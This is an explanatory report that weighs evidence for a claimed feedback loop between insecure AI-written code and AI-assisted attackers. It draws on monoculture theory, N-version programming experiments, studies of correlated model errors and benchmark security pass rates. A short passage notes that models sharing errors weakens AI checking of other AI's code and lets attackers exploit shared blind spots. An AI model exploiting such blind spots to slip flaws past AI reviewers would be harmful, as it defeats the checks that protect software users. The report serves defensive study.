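# AI-Written Vulnerabilities and AI Attackers: The Evidence for a Feedback Loop

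## What the claimed loop is and what each link requires

AI coding assistants are models or agents that write or edit software on request, and they produce a growing share of the world's code. Some of that code contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone do what the software's owner did not permit. AI has also become good at finding vulnerabilities, which helps both those who want to fix them and those who want to break in. An AI attacker is a person or group that uses AI to find or exploit vulnerabilities, or an AI agent that does so itself. Some researchers and security companies warn that AI coding assistants and AI attackers may reinforce each other. In the loop they describe, assistants write flawed code, AI attackers find the flaws easily, and the flawed code leads assistants to write more flawed code. This warning combines several claims, and each could be true even if the others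 are false.

### Vulnerabilities and how people find them

A public library's website might have a box for a reader's surname. A program pastes the surname between two quotation marks to build a database command like "find the reader called 'Smith'". This fails for a reader named O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, the leftover letters make the command invalid, and the page shows an error. The error exposes a serious flaw. Text typed by a visitor reaches the database as part of a command, so an attacker could type text chosen to change what the command does.

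Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database commands. It arises because developers "fail to treat user-supplied content as potentially malicious", according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued this alert after attacks through one file-transfer product hit thousands of organisations. The long-established fix is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never act as a command. The database product MySQL introduced the technique in 2004.

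*Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, reproduces the official definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that secrets leak, someone tampers with data, or the service stops working. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines that term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The surname box is one such point, and an upload button would be another, whether or not the code behind it has a flaw.

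Two public lists with similar names track these flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists types of flaw; SQL injection is CWE-89. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products, so a SQL injection hole in one version of one program gets its own CVE number. The CWE list held 956 weaknesses in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE drew on 39,080 CVE records for its 2025 ranking of the most dangerous types, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. Cross-site scripting is a related mistake in which untrusted text runs as code in other people's browsers.

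CWE entries range from very abstract to very precise, so "the same flaw" is ambiguous. Two programs may both contain SQL injection and have nothing else in common, or they may contain the same faulty lines. Knowing those lines helps an attacker much more than knowing that SQL injection is common.

Programmers look for flaws in three main ways. In static analysis, a tool called a scanner inspects source code without running it and flags passages that match known bad patterns. In testing, programmers run the program on awkward inputs, such as the name O'Brien, to see what happens. In human review, another programmer reads the code. Scanners take little effort to run on thousands of programs, so large studies rely on them heavily, but a scanner warning is not a proven vulnerability. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues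 (2026) checked a random sample of warnings by hand and found that 82% of those from the scanner CodeQL and 74% of those from Semgrep pointed to insecure code. Even insecure code may be where no outsider can reach it. Scanners also tend to miss flaws of omission, such as a page that should require a password but doesn't.

Vibe coding drops the safeguard of human review. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* describes it as building software with AI tools and minimal human input. In practice, someone describes a program, the assistant writes it, and nobody reads the code closely. Hanqing Zhao, who tracks vulnerabilities in AI-written code at the Georgia Institute of Technology, conceded in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that not reading the code is "the whole point". He still wants people to read it before release, as skeptically as they would read a junior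 colleague's work.

### The four links

Taken apart, the claimed loop is a chain of four links:

1. Coding assistants write flawed code in large volume.
2. The flaws repeat across unrelated programs.
3. AI attackers find these flaws more cheaply than other flaws.
4. The results feed back into more insecure code.

The claim about volume is the least demanding, because it does not require assistants to write worse code than people do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found that defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. At those rates, the number of defects also doubles every 42 months, growing by about 22% a year. An assistant that made as many errors per line as a person but wrote much faster would speed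 up that growth. The claim does require that the flaws survive into released software, since flaws that a scanner or reviewer catches before release harm nobody.

The repetition link requires flaws to be correlated, meaning that they tend to appear together across separate programs because the same model wrote them. If an assistant made its mistakes at random, a thousand programs would have a thousand unrelated problems, and an attacker would have to work on each one afresh. Evidence for this link has to show that programs from one model resemble each other in their flaws more than programs from separate human teams do. Showing that AI-written programs often contain SQL injection flaws is not enough, since human-written programs often do as well.

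The claim about attackers is also a comparison between AI-written and other software, though writers on the subject often leave out the other software. An AI that easily finds flaws in all software endangers all of it, and its success isn't evidence of anything special about AI-written code. The link holds only if the same attacker, with the same effort, has more success against AI-written programs. One possible reason is that AI-written programs repeat the same flaws, so what an attacker learns from one would help with the next. The flaws might also be simpler, or be in programs that nobody maintains.

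The last link in the claimed loop does not depend on attackers. Insecure code can influence later code even if no one ever attacks it, and a successful break-in does not by itself make any assistant write worse software. Flawed code therefore has two separate effects rather than forming a loop. It gives attackers something to find, and it may shape the code that comes after it. Proof that attackers benefit from AI-written flaws would be worrying, but it would not show that the loop exists.

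### Three things called a feedback loop

A feedback loop, strictly, is a process whose output returns as one of its inputs. People in this debate use the term for three things, and only two of them fit that definition.

One is a training loop. Models learn to program largely from public code, and public repositories contain plenty of known vulnerabilities. As assistants write more of that code, later models will learn from it. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) says that today's outputs "are likely to become tomorrow's training data", with an effect on future models that was not yet known. If a model reproduces flaws at the rate at which they occur in its training data, training its successor on its output leaves that rate unchanged. For the rate to rise, each generation has to add flaws beyond those it copies, and developers have to fail to filter them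 out or train against them. The security company Radware's prediction, in *Synthetic Vulnerabilities*, of "a permanent decline in the security baseline of all generated code" depends on both conditions.

A project loop is quicker and needs no retraining. An assistant that adds a page to an existing program usually works from some of the program's files and tends to follow their conventions. If the library's surname search pastes text into a command, the assistant may build the new title search the same way, and it can then work from both pages next time. This could happen within an afternoon, inside one company, even if the model's training data was spotless. Cleaning up the project would therefore help, even if cleaning up the training data did not.

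Unlike the others, the arms race does not require feedback. AI finds flaws while AI also writes new ones, and the question is which happens faster. Better flaw-finding does not make assistants write worse code, and if developers respond to attacks by training safer assistants, it leads to safer code. The race still matters a great deal for how dangerous the world's software is.

### The strong claim and the sceptical reply

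People who hold the strong version think that shared models create a structural weakness in software as a whole, rather than one caused by individual carelessness. Zhao told Georgia Tech that because millions of developers use the same models, one should expect "the same bugs showing up across different projects", and that an attacker who finds a pattern in one AI-written codebase can look for it in thousands of others. Kordonsky and colleagues studied 1,050 programs written by six AI models and concluded that many of the flaws reflect "stable model-level coding habits". They argue that the usual practice of testing generated programs one at a time misses this risk, because it shows up only across many programs.

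Radware goes further and describes "synthetic vulnerabilities" that appear only in AI-generated code. Its main example is a function that looks tidy and professional but contains "a textbook SQL Injection vulnerability", a flaw people have been writing for decades. The example supports the idea that AI-written flaws can appear in unusually professional-looking code, but not that the flaws are new. Radware also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

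Sceptics start from this point. Developers with vastly different coding practices "are all capable of introducing the same common type of weaknesses", according to MITRE's *New to CWE*, and the existence of a standard list of types supports this. SQL injection has been labelled "unforgivable" since at least 2007, according to CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, and vendors have kept shipping products with it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" in a March 2026 speech reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, and he described AI coding as a huge opportunity to change that. But he added that the tools must not "introduce or propagate unintended vulnerabilities", and his agency says that AI-generated code currently carries intolerable risks for many organisations. Another sceptical argument is that the problem lies more with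 the user than the model. Research covered in Help Net Security's *AI writes code like a junior dev, and security is feeling it* found that AI code does not necessarily contain more SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The researchers worried more about people with no security knowledge putting applications online.

The sceptics' other argument is that defenders have AI too. In April 2026 Mozilla released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities it had found in its Firefox browser using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic (Mozilla, *The zero-days are numbered*). An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. In *Claude Mythos Has Found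 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

For much AI-written software, that condition is doubtful. A booking system that a shop owner vibe-coded over a weekend lacks Firefox's security team and automatic updates. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's warning that finding vulnerabilities does not improve security without a process for fixing them. Defects are also finite only in code that stops growing. The Firefox result still counts against one part of the strong claim. People wrote most of that browser over two decades, and AI found hundreds of flaws in it, so easily found flaws are not unique to AI-written code.

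Both camps accept that AI models and people repeat mistakes. Much of their disagreement is over whether sharing a model gives separate programs more similar flaws than sharing textbooks, frameworks and copied snippets already did. That comparison is missing, and the two effects are even harder to tell apart because, as Ji and colleagues note, models inherit some of their flaws from human code in the training data.

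### What each kind of evidence can establish

Work on software monoculture, in which many systems run the same code or design, suggests that if programs share flaws, one successful attack may reach many of them. Theory can also show that a training loop could make code steadily worse, but it cannot establish how similar AI-written programs are or whether any decline has begun.

Controlled tests, in which researchers give models set tasks and inspect the code, can show that a model writes flaws, but they are a poor measure of how often it does so in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues gave five models the same 67 requests for C programs and ran the results through an automated checker, which found bugs in almost half of them. But the requests came from a set written to provoke bugs, and the models date from early 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to the code a working programmer gets from an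 assistant today. It is also hard to compare with results from other studies, which use different languages, checkers and wording.

Repetition is better suited to such tests, because researchers can ask for the same feature many times and compare the answers. They also need a set of human-written programs with the same features, but Kordonsky and colleagues studied only AI-written ones. They also note that they predict scanner warnings, not working attacks, so their results are more direct evidence about repetition than about what attackers gain from it. A fair test of what attackers gain would run the same AI attacker against matched AI-written and human-written programs and compare the resources it used. To test the training and project loops, researchers can plant insecure code in the training data or the project and measure what the model writes afterwards. This shows whether the mechanism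 works, but how strongly it works in commercial models depends on their training data, about which companies disclose little.

Measurements of public code are closer to real use than laboratory tests, but they make it harder to establish which code an AI wrote. Zhao's group at Georgia Tech searched more than 43,000 security advisories, traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it, and checked that change for the signature of an AI tool. By April 2026 they had confirmed 74 AI-linked vulnerabilities in released software. About 18 were from the second half of 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. The total is surely too low, because the method misses any code whose author removed the signature, and Zhao says that two tools dominate the count partly because they leave the clearest traces. The rise could reflect worse AI-written code, more of it, or more of it carrying a signature.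 Nobody can turn the count into a rate, or compare it with the rate for human-written code, without knowing how much AI-written code went into those projects.

Incident reports can prove that a particular attack happened, and sometimes that AI wrote the flawed code or helped the attacker. To support the claim about easier discovery, a report would have to show both that AI wrote the code and that AI helped the attacker. Even then, it would describe only one case, without recording which human-written systems the same attacker tried or passed over. Victims also often don't know or don't say who wrote the faulty lines. Incident reports provide almost no evidence about the training loop, because a break-in shows that a flaw existed but almost never where the model learned it.

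## Theory of shared flaws and software monoculture

Security researchers worried about shared flaws long before AI wrote code. They borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of genetically identical ones. The theory of software monoculture explains how shared flaws can make the world's software more dangerous even if no individual program gets worse. It also gives reasons to think that shared flaws can be easier to remove.

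### The case for diversity

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) wrote in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that someone who developed an attack on one machine could probably reuse it on thousands of others, because they ran almost identical software. They argued that if attackers had to tailor each attack to its target, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort, and those sites could adopt stronger protection. They accepted that uniformity makes programs easier to debug, distribute and maintain, so they wanted to vary only details that users never notice.

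Their trial concerned the buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more text than it has reserved memory for, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring data. The attacker has to know how the memory is laid out. Forrest and colleagues altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it padded larger blocks of memory by a random amount. Each compilation produced a program that did the same job with a different layout. This defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program, although the underlying flaw remained. In tests of two other programs, the padding had a negligible effect on speed. Random layouts would not protect the library's surname box, however, because SQL injection exploits how a program handles text, regardless of where it keeps its data.

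Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, used the monoculture argument against Microsoft, whose Windows system made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguished redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a backup generator for power cuts. It works well against random faults but does little against a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, because the worm can infect the spares too. Only diversification, the use of more than one kind of system, limits that spread. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the installed machines in a government or critical industry, though one worm could still reach half of them under that rule.

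The report was contentious. Its publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Daniel Geer lost his job as a security company's chief technology officer after co-writing it, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003), the technology writer Jon Udell agreed that the monoculture was a global security risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add randomised diversity to Windows Vista, which was closer to Forrest and colleagues' proposal than to a cap on market share. This showed that a dominant product can contain some diversity.

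### Independent authors, shared mistakes

Diversification rests on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers once relied heavily on this assumption in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently and rarely, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

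Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to a calculation from each program's failure rate in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight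 programs failed.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not at a computer's limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They also thought that testing might catch individual slips but miss shared misconceptions. They warned that their result came from one small application and did not prove N-version programming useless. Some of its proponents still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy.

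The experiment shows why any claim about AI-written code needs a human comparison: people working separately also fail together more often than chance predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different coding tools often did not prevent shared failures. Among the 158 pairs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87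 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The students' programs shared about ten times as many failures as independence predicts, and the AI tools' programs shared under four times as many. The lower ratio does not show that AI is more diverse, because one AI-written program failed more than 10,000 times, which accounts for most of the shared failures that independence predicts and so makes the ratio smaller. Within single programming languages, the ratio ranged from about 17 to 155. Voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs, largely because the other two could outvote a very bad program.

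A larger experiment separates the effect of a shared model from that of a shared task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 contest problems. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Rewording the request made almost no difference. The study measured ordinary errors rather than vulnerabilities, and the models were mostly small or old by late 2026. Still, the results suggest that programs from the same model share more failures than the shared problem alone would cause.

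### When everyone uses the same model

A monoculture can do harm even without an attacker. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose takes the next name from the same list, with the same errors, whereas if both rank the candidates themselves, the second firm's choice reflects an independent judgement. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither adopted it.

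How much this matters is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The result applies only partly to software, because two programs can use the same good code, whereas two firms cannot hire the same person. The incentive problem still applies, since a developer has good reason to pick the best coding assistant and little reason to care that thousands of others have picked it too.

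Spreading developers across several companies' models may not prevent shared flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlap heavily. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

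Few studies compare how strongly errors correlate among models and among people. One that does, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found that the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from an earlier study, so the people and the models did not answer the same questions.

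None of this work measured security flaws, and results from multiple-choice tests may not apply to code, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. It is too early to assume that coding assistants' flaws will converge as the models improve.

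Shared errors also weaken the case for having one AI check another's code. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. Each model's accuracy mattered more than the difference between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the worry to security, arguing that attackers can use any blind spots shared by the models that write, defend and attack software.

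*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public entries to data-science contests and found that their wording had become more alike, but found no such convergence in how contestants approached the problems. One example is the "seed", an arbitrary number that many programs need to make random results repeatable. By May 2026, 92% of the entries that set a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, up from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared. Burtch thinks people's code converges in the choices they leave to the AI and stays diverse in the choices they make themselves. If so, security choices may be especially likely to converge, because someone who asks for a login page will probably describe how it should look and leave the handling of passwords to the assistant. Experiments on repeated requests, covered later, test whether assistants make the same insecure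 choices each time.

### What correlation changes

Suppose that 1,000 applications each have a 10% chance of containing a certain flaw. The expected number of flawed applications is 100. This is true whether or not the flaws are correlated, because correlation has no effect on an average. It changes how far the actual number is likely to be from 100. The variance, a measure of this spread, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

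Here n is the number of applications, p is the chance that each one has the flaw, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. The correlation is 0 if finding the flaw in one application doesn't change the chance of finding it in another, and 1 if both always have the flaw or both lack it. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent flaws, which is 90 here. The part in brackets multiplies that variance, and contains n − 1 because each application can be correlated with every other one. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

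If the flaws are independent, the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the number of flawed applications will almost always be between 70 and 130. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by about 51 and raises the standard deviation to about 68. If the flaws are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 300, with a 90% chance that none of the applications has the flaw and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

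Even a correlation as small as 0.05 can matter, and it is easy to produce. For example, one assistant might write all 1,000 applications, with even odds that it tends to introduce a particular flaw. If it does, 16.7% of the applications will contain the flaw; if not, 3.3% will. The average is still 10%, and the correlation is 0.05. If security experts can repair 150 applications in an emergency, the number of flawed applications would almost never exceed that limit if the flaws were independent. With the assistant's possible tendency, it would exceed the limit a little under half the time.

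The formula counts flawed applications, not successful attacks, so it leaves out Forrest and colleagues' argument about attackers' effort. If an attacker has to study each of 100 flawed applications separately, most may not be worth attacking, but if the work done on one carries over to the other 99, all of them may be worth attacking. Correlation can therefore increase the expected damage even though the expected number of flawed applications stays at 100. This requires the flaws to be similar in detail, not only in type.

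### Libraries, templates and fixing in bulk

Programs shared code long before AI. According to surveys and analysis cited by Geer and Corman in *Almost Too Big to Fail*, more than 90% of modern applications are assembled largely from other people's components. These are usually libraries, packages of ready-made code that many programs use. Heartbleed, a serious flaw made public in 2014, was in an encryption library that thousands of large companies relied on. According to Schneier on Security, a Google researcher reported it on April 1 and another company found it independently two days later. The researchers quietly warned some of the larger companies before the public announcement. Users still had to install the fix, but they all needed the same one and could look up whether they had the faulty version.

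A repeated AI template lacks these advantages. If an assistant writes the same faulty surname search for a thousand library websites, it generates the code afresh each time, so the copies have no common maintainer who could issue a patch, no version number to check and no list of the sites that contain them. A CVE entry for one website would not alert the other 999. The copies may also differ in their names and structure, which can make an attack harder to reuse but also makes the copies harder for defenders to recognise.

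Critics of the monoculture argument can reply that sameness helps defenders too. Once a company knows that its assistant makes a certain mistake, it can write one scanner rule, search all its projects and have the assistant correct every match. Unrelated mistakes would each need a separate investigation. Attackers can search for the pattern as well, but the company can inspect its private source code before release. The assistant's developer can do even more by correcting the habit in the model, which improves all the code it writes from then on.

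These are strong points, but they apply to different code. A model update slows the arrival of new flaws, but it does not fix existing programs and could spread a new mistake. A bulk search can speed up the removal of flaws from existing programs, but only if someone responsible for them runs it. The number of flaws left depends on how fast new ones arrive and how fast old ones are removed.

### The stock of unfixed flaws

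In a hypothetical group of programs, 120 new flaws appear each month, and owners remove 10% of the existing flaws by repairing them or taking programs offline. The total grows if there are 500 flaws, because owners remove only 50 a month, and shrinks if there are 2,000, because they remove 200. It settles when owners remove flaws as fast as new ones appear. That total is the number of new flaws per month divided by the monthly removal rate, or 120 / 0.10 = 1,200.

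AI can change both numbers:

| New flaws per month | Share removed per month | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 1,200 |
| 240 | 10% | 2,400 |
| 240 | 15% | 1,600 |
| 240 | 20% | 1,200 |
| 120 | 20% | 600 |

If AI doubles both the arrival of flaws and the rate of removal, the stock stays at 1,200, because twice as many flaws arrive but each lasts half as long on average. But if new flaws double at once and the removal rate doubles only a year later, the stock will be about 2,060 by the end of that year.

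Even if the stock of flaws stays constant, the danger can grow, because attackers have AI too. Suppose attackers find 1% of a stock of 1,200 flaws each month, or 12 flaws. If AI also doubles their success rate, they find 24. To bring that back down to 12 while 240 new flaws arrive each month, defenders would have to halve the stock to 600, which requires removing 40% a month, four times their original rate rather than twice.

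The removal rate also depends on how quickly users install patches. Geer and colleagues noted that a patch for the flaw used by the Slammer worm had existed for six months when the worm struck. Some users didn't understand patching, and some operators of critical systems were afraid to install patches without long testing.

### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

An older dispute concerns whether removing flaws makes much difference. Eric Rescorla raised it in 2004 in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, and Schneier later asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) illustrated the difference in *The Undiscovered* with an example. Fixing one vulnerability is a clear improvement if a program has six, but it makes no detectable difference if the program has six thousand, and the effort might then be better spent elsewhere.

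*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) compares the views of two security writers, Geer and Schneier. Geer believed that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough" for someone to corner the market in them. Schneier considered them plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones "greatly improve[s] software security". The paper concludes that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that researchers can nearly exhaust the flaws in a heavily studied program like the Chrome browser, but that new flaws keep appearing elsewhere because the world's code is so vast and changes so fast.

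The number of fixes does not settle whether the supply of flaws is sparse, even though fixes might be expected to become rarer as a sparse supply runs out. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined the vulnerability records of Mozilla and two Apache server programs. For Mozilla and one of the server programs, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. A steady stream of fixes may therefore reflect steady staffing as much as an endless supply of flaws.

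Geer suggested estimating the number of flaws in a program with a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch and mark 41 frogs, release them, and later catch 62, of which six have marks. Since about a tenth of the second catch has marks, the 41 marked frogs should be about a tenth of the population, which gives an estimate of roughly 420. For software, two teams would search the program separately and use the overlap between their findings. However, the method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch. If both teams used the same AI model, they would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. With an overlap of 30 instead of six, the estimate would drop to about 85, and the teams could conclude that few flaws remained when there were still many.

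Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find also affects which side benefits from AI. According to Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, each side until recently examined only a small part of the world's software. They seldom found the same flaws, so a defender's fix rarely removed one that an attacker had found. If AI lets both sides search thoroughly, their findings will overlap more, and each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has found or soon would have. Sharing a model would have the same effect, because a defender who searches first with the attacker's model can remove the flaws that the attacker would have found.

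AI should therefore favour defenders in software like Firefox, where developers can repair flaws faster than new ones appear and get the fixes to users quickly. Attackers should benefit more where new flaws appear faster than anyone repairs them, as is likely in unmaintained vibe-coded applications. Chauvin expects AI discovery to favour defence eventually but predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because patches take time to reach users. No single patch can fix every regenerated copy of a flawed template, so each copy stays vulnerable until its owner repairs it or takes it offline.

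## Controlled tests of how often AI writes insecure code

How fast AI adds flaws to software depends partly on how often it writes insecure code. Researchers estimate this by giving models programming tasks that have both a safe and an unsafe solution, then checking whether the answers are secure. Published failure rates range from about 11% to more than 70%, largely because researchers use different tasks and different ways of checking the answers.

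### The standard design

One of the tasks in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) is to complete a short Python function that fetches a user's details from a database. The model has to replace a comment with code that retrieves the record matching a supplied ID. If it pastes the ID into the database command, the function has a SQL injection flaw, which a prepared statement would avoid. Both versions return the right record for an ordinary ID. The instructions don't mention security because Veracode, a security company, wants to know what a model does when the programmer is thinking only about getting the feature to work.

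The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the generated code shows none of the flaws tested for. Researchers pick tasks that can be done securely or insecurely, but plenty of ordinary code, such as the layout of a page, offers no such choice. A pass rate of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode has sometimes blurred this distinction. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) concluded from such tasks that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities".

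### From Copilot to coding agents

In the best-known early test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 scenarios in which it could introduce a serious flaw. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Such confidence is also a risk if it leads people to skip checks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which novices overestimated the reliability of AI output and spent less time verifying it.

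The models in both studies are now several generations old. Veracode found that the share of AI-written answers with valid syntax has risen from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95%. Assistants have also become agents, which work differently. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that an agent can read the surrounding code, then compile and test what it has written, while many security studies still test the model on its own. Veracode's study also tests the model this way.

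In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026), who reviews security tools, aimed to extend Pearce and colleagues' work to newer models. Cankurt wrote 89 new requests for everyday features such as login forms and file uploads and sent them to six models in February 2026. Of the 534 answers, 25.1% contained at least one confirmed vulnerability. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 19.1%, and three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, tied for the highest, at 29.2%. The two tests differ too much to treat the overall rate as a fall from the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found five years earlier. Cankurt's requests were for Python and JavaScript, whereas many of Pearce and colleagues' were for C, where memory errors are a constant hazard.

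### Veracode's series

Veracode has repeated the same test since 2025, so its results are easier to compare over time. The 80 tasks cover four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography (using encryption that attackers can break) and log injection. In log injection, a program copies a visitor's text into its activity log without removing line breaks, which lets the visitor forge entries. Veracode's own scanner checks the answers.

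The first edition, in July 2025, covered more than 100 models, which had an average pass rate of 55%. A year later the average was 56%. In October 2026 it reached 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the "first meaningful gain" since the series began. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol led with 73% each. The blog post *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down the October results by flaw type. Those results appear below with Veracode's earlier figures and the simple average of the four types.

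| Edition | Headline average | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Average of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 86% | 80% | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% | 49% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% | 49% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87% | 84% | 18% | 13% | 50% |

A model can learn to use prepared statements and strong encryption as fixed habits, because a prepared statement is the right choice whether or not the text comes from a visitor, and strong encryption is always better than weak encryption. Log injection is harder to avoid because many values a program logs are harmless, and the dangerous ones may have passed through several functions since a visitor typed them. To know which values to clean, a programmer has to trace each one back to its source.

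Veracode's scanner does this tracing across a whole application, but each task shows the model only one function. Veracode acknowledged in 2025 that the models "have no way of determining" which values are unsafe, so part of the low score reflects missing information. A model could still avoid the flaw by writing code that removes line breaks from everything it logs, but most don't.

Cross-site scripting also depends on where text comes from, but web programmers have standard ways to insert any text into a page safely, and many frameworks apply them automatically. A model can learn these methods from recent code without tracing where the text came from. According to Vonk, Veracode attributes the gain from 15% to 18% to this, and its co-founder Chris Wysopal said the gain did not prove that models track which inputs come from users and where they go.

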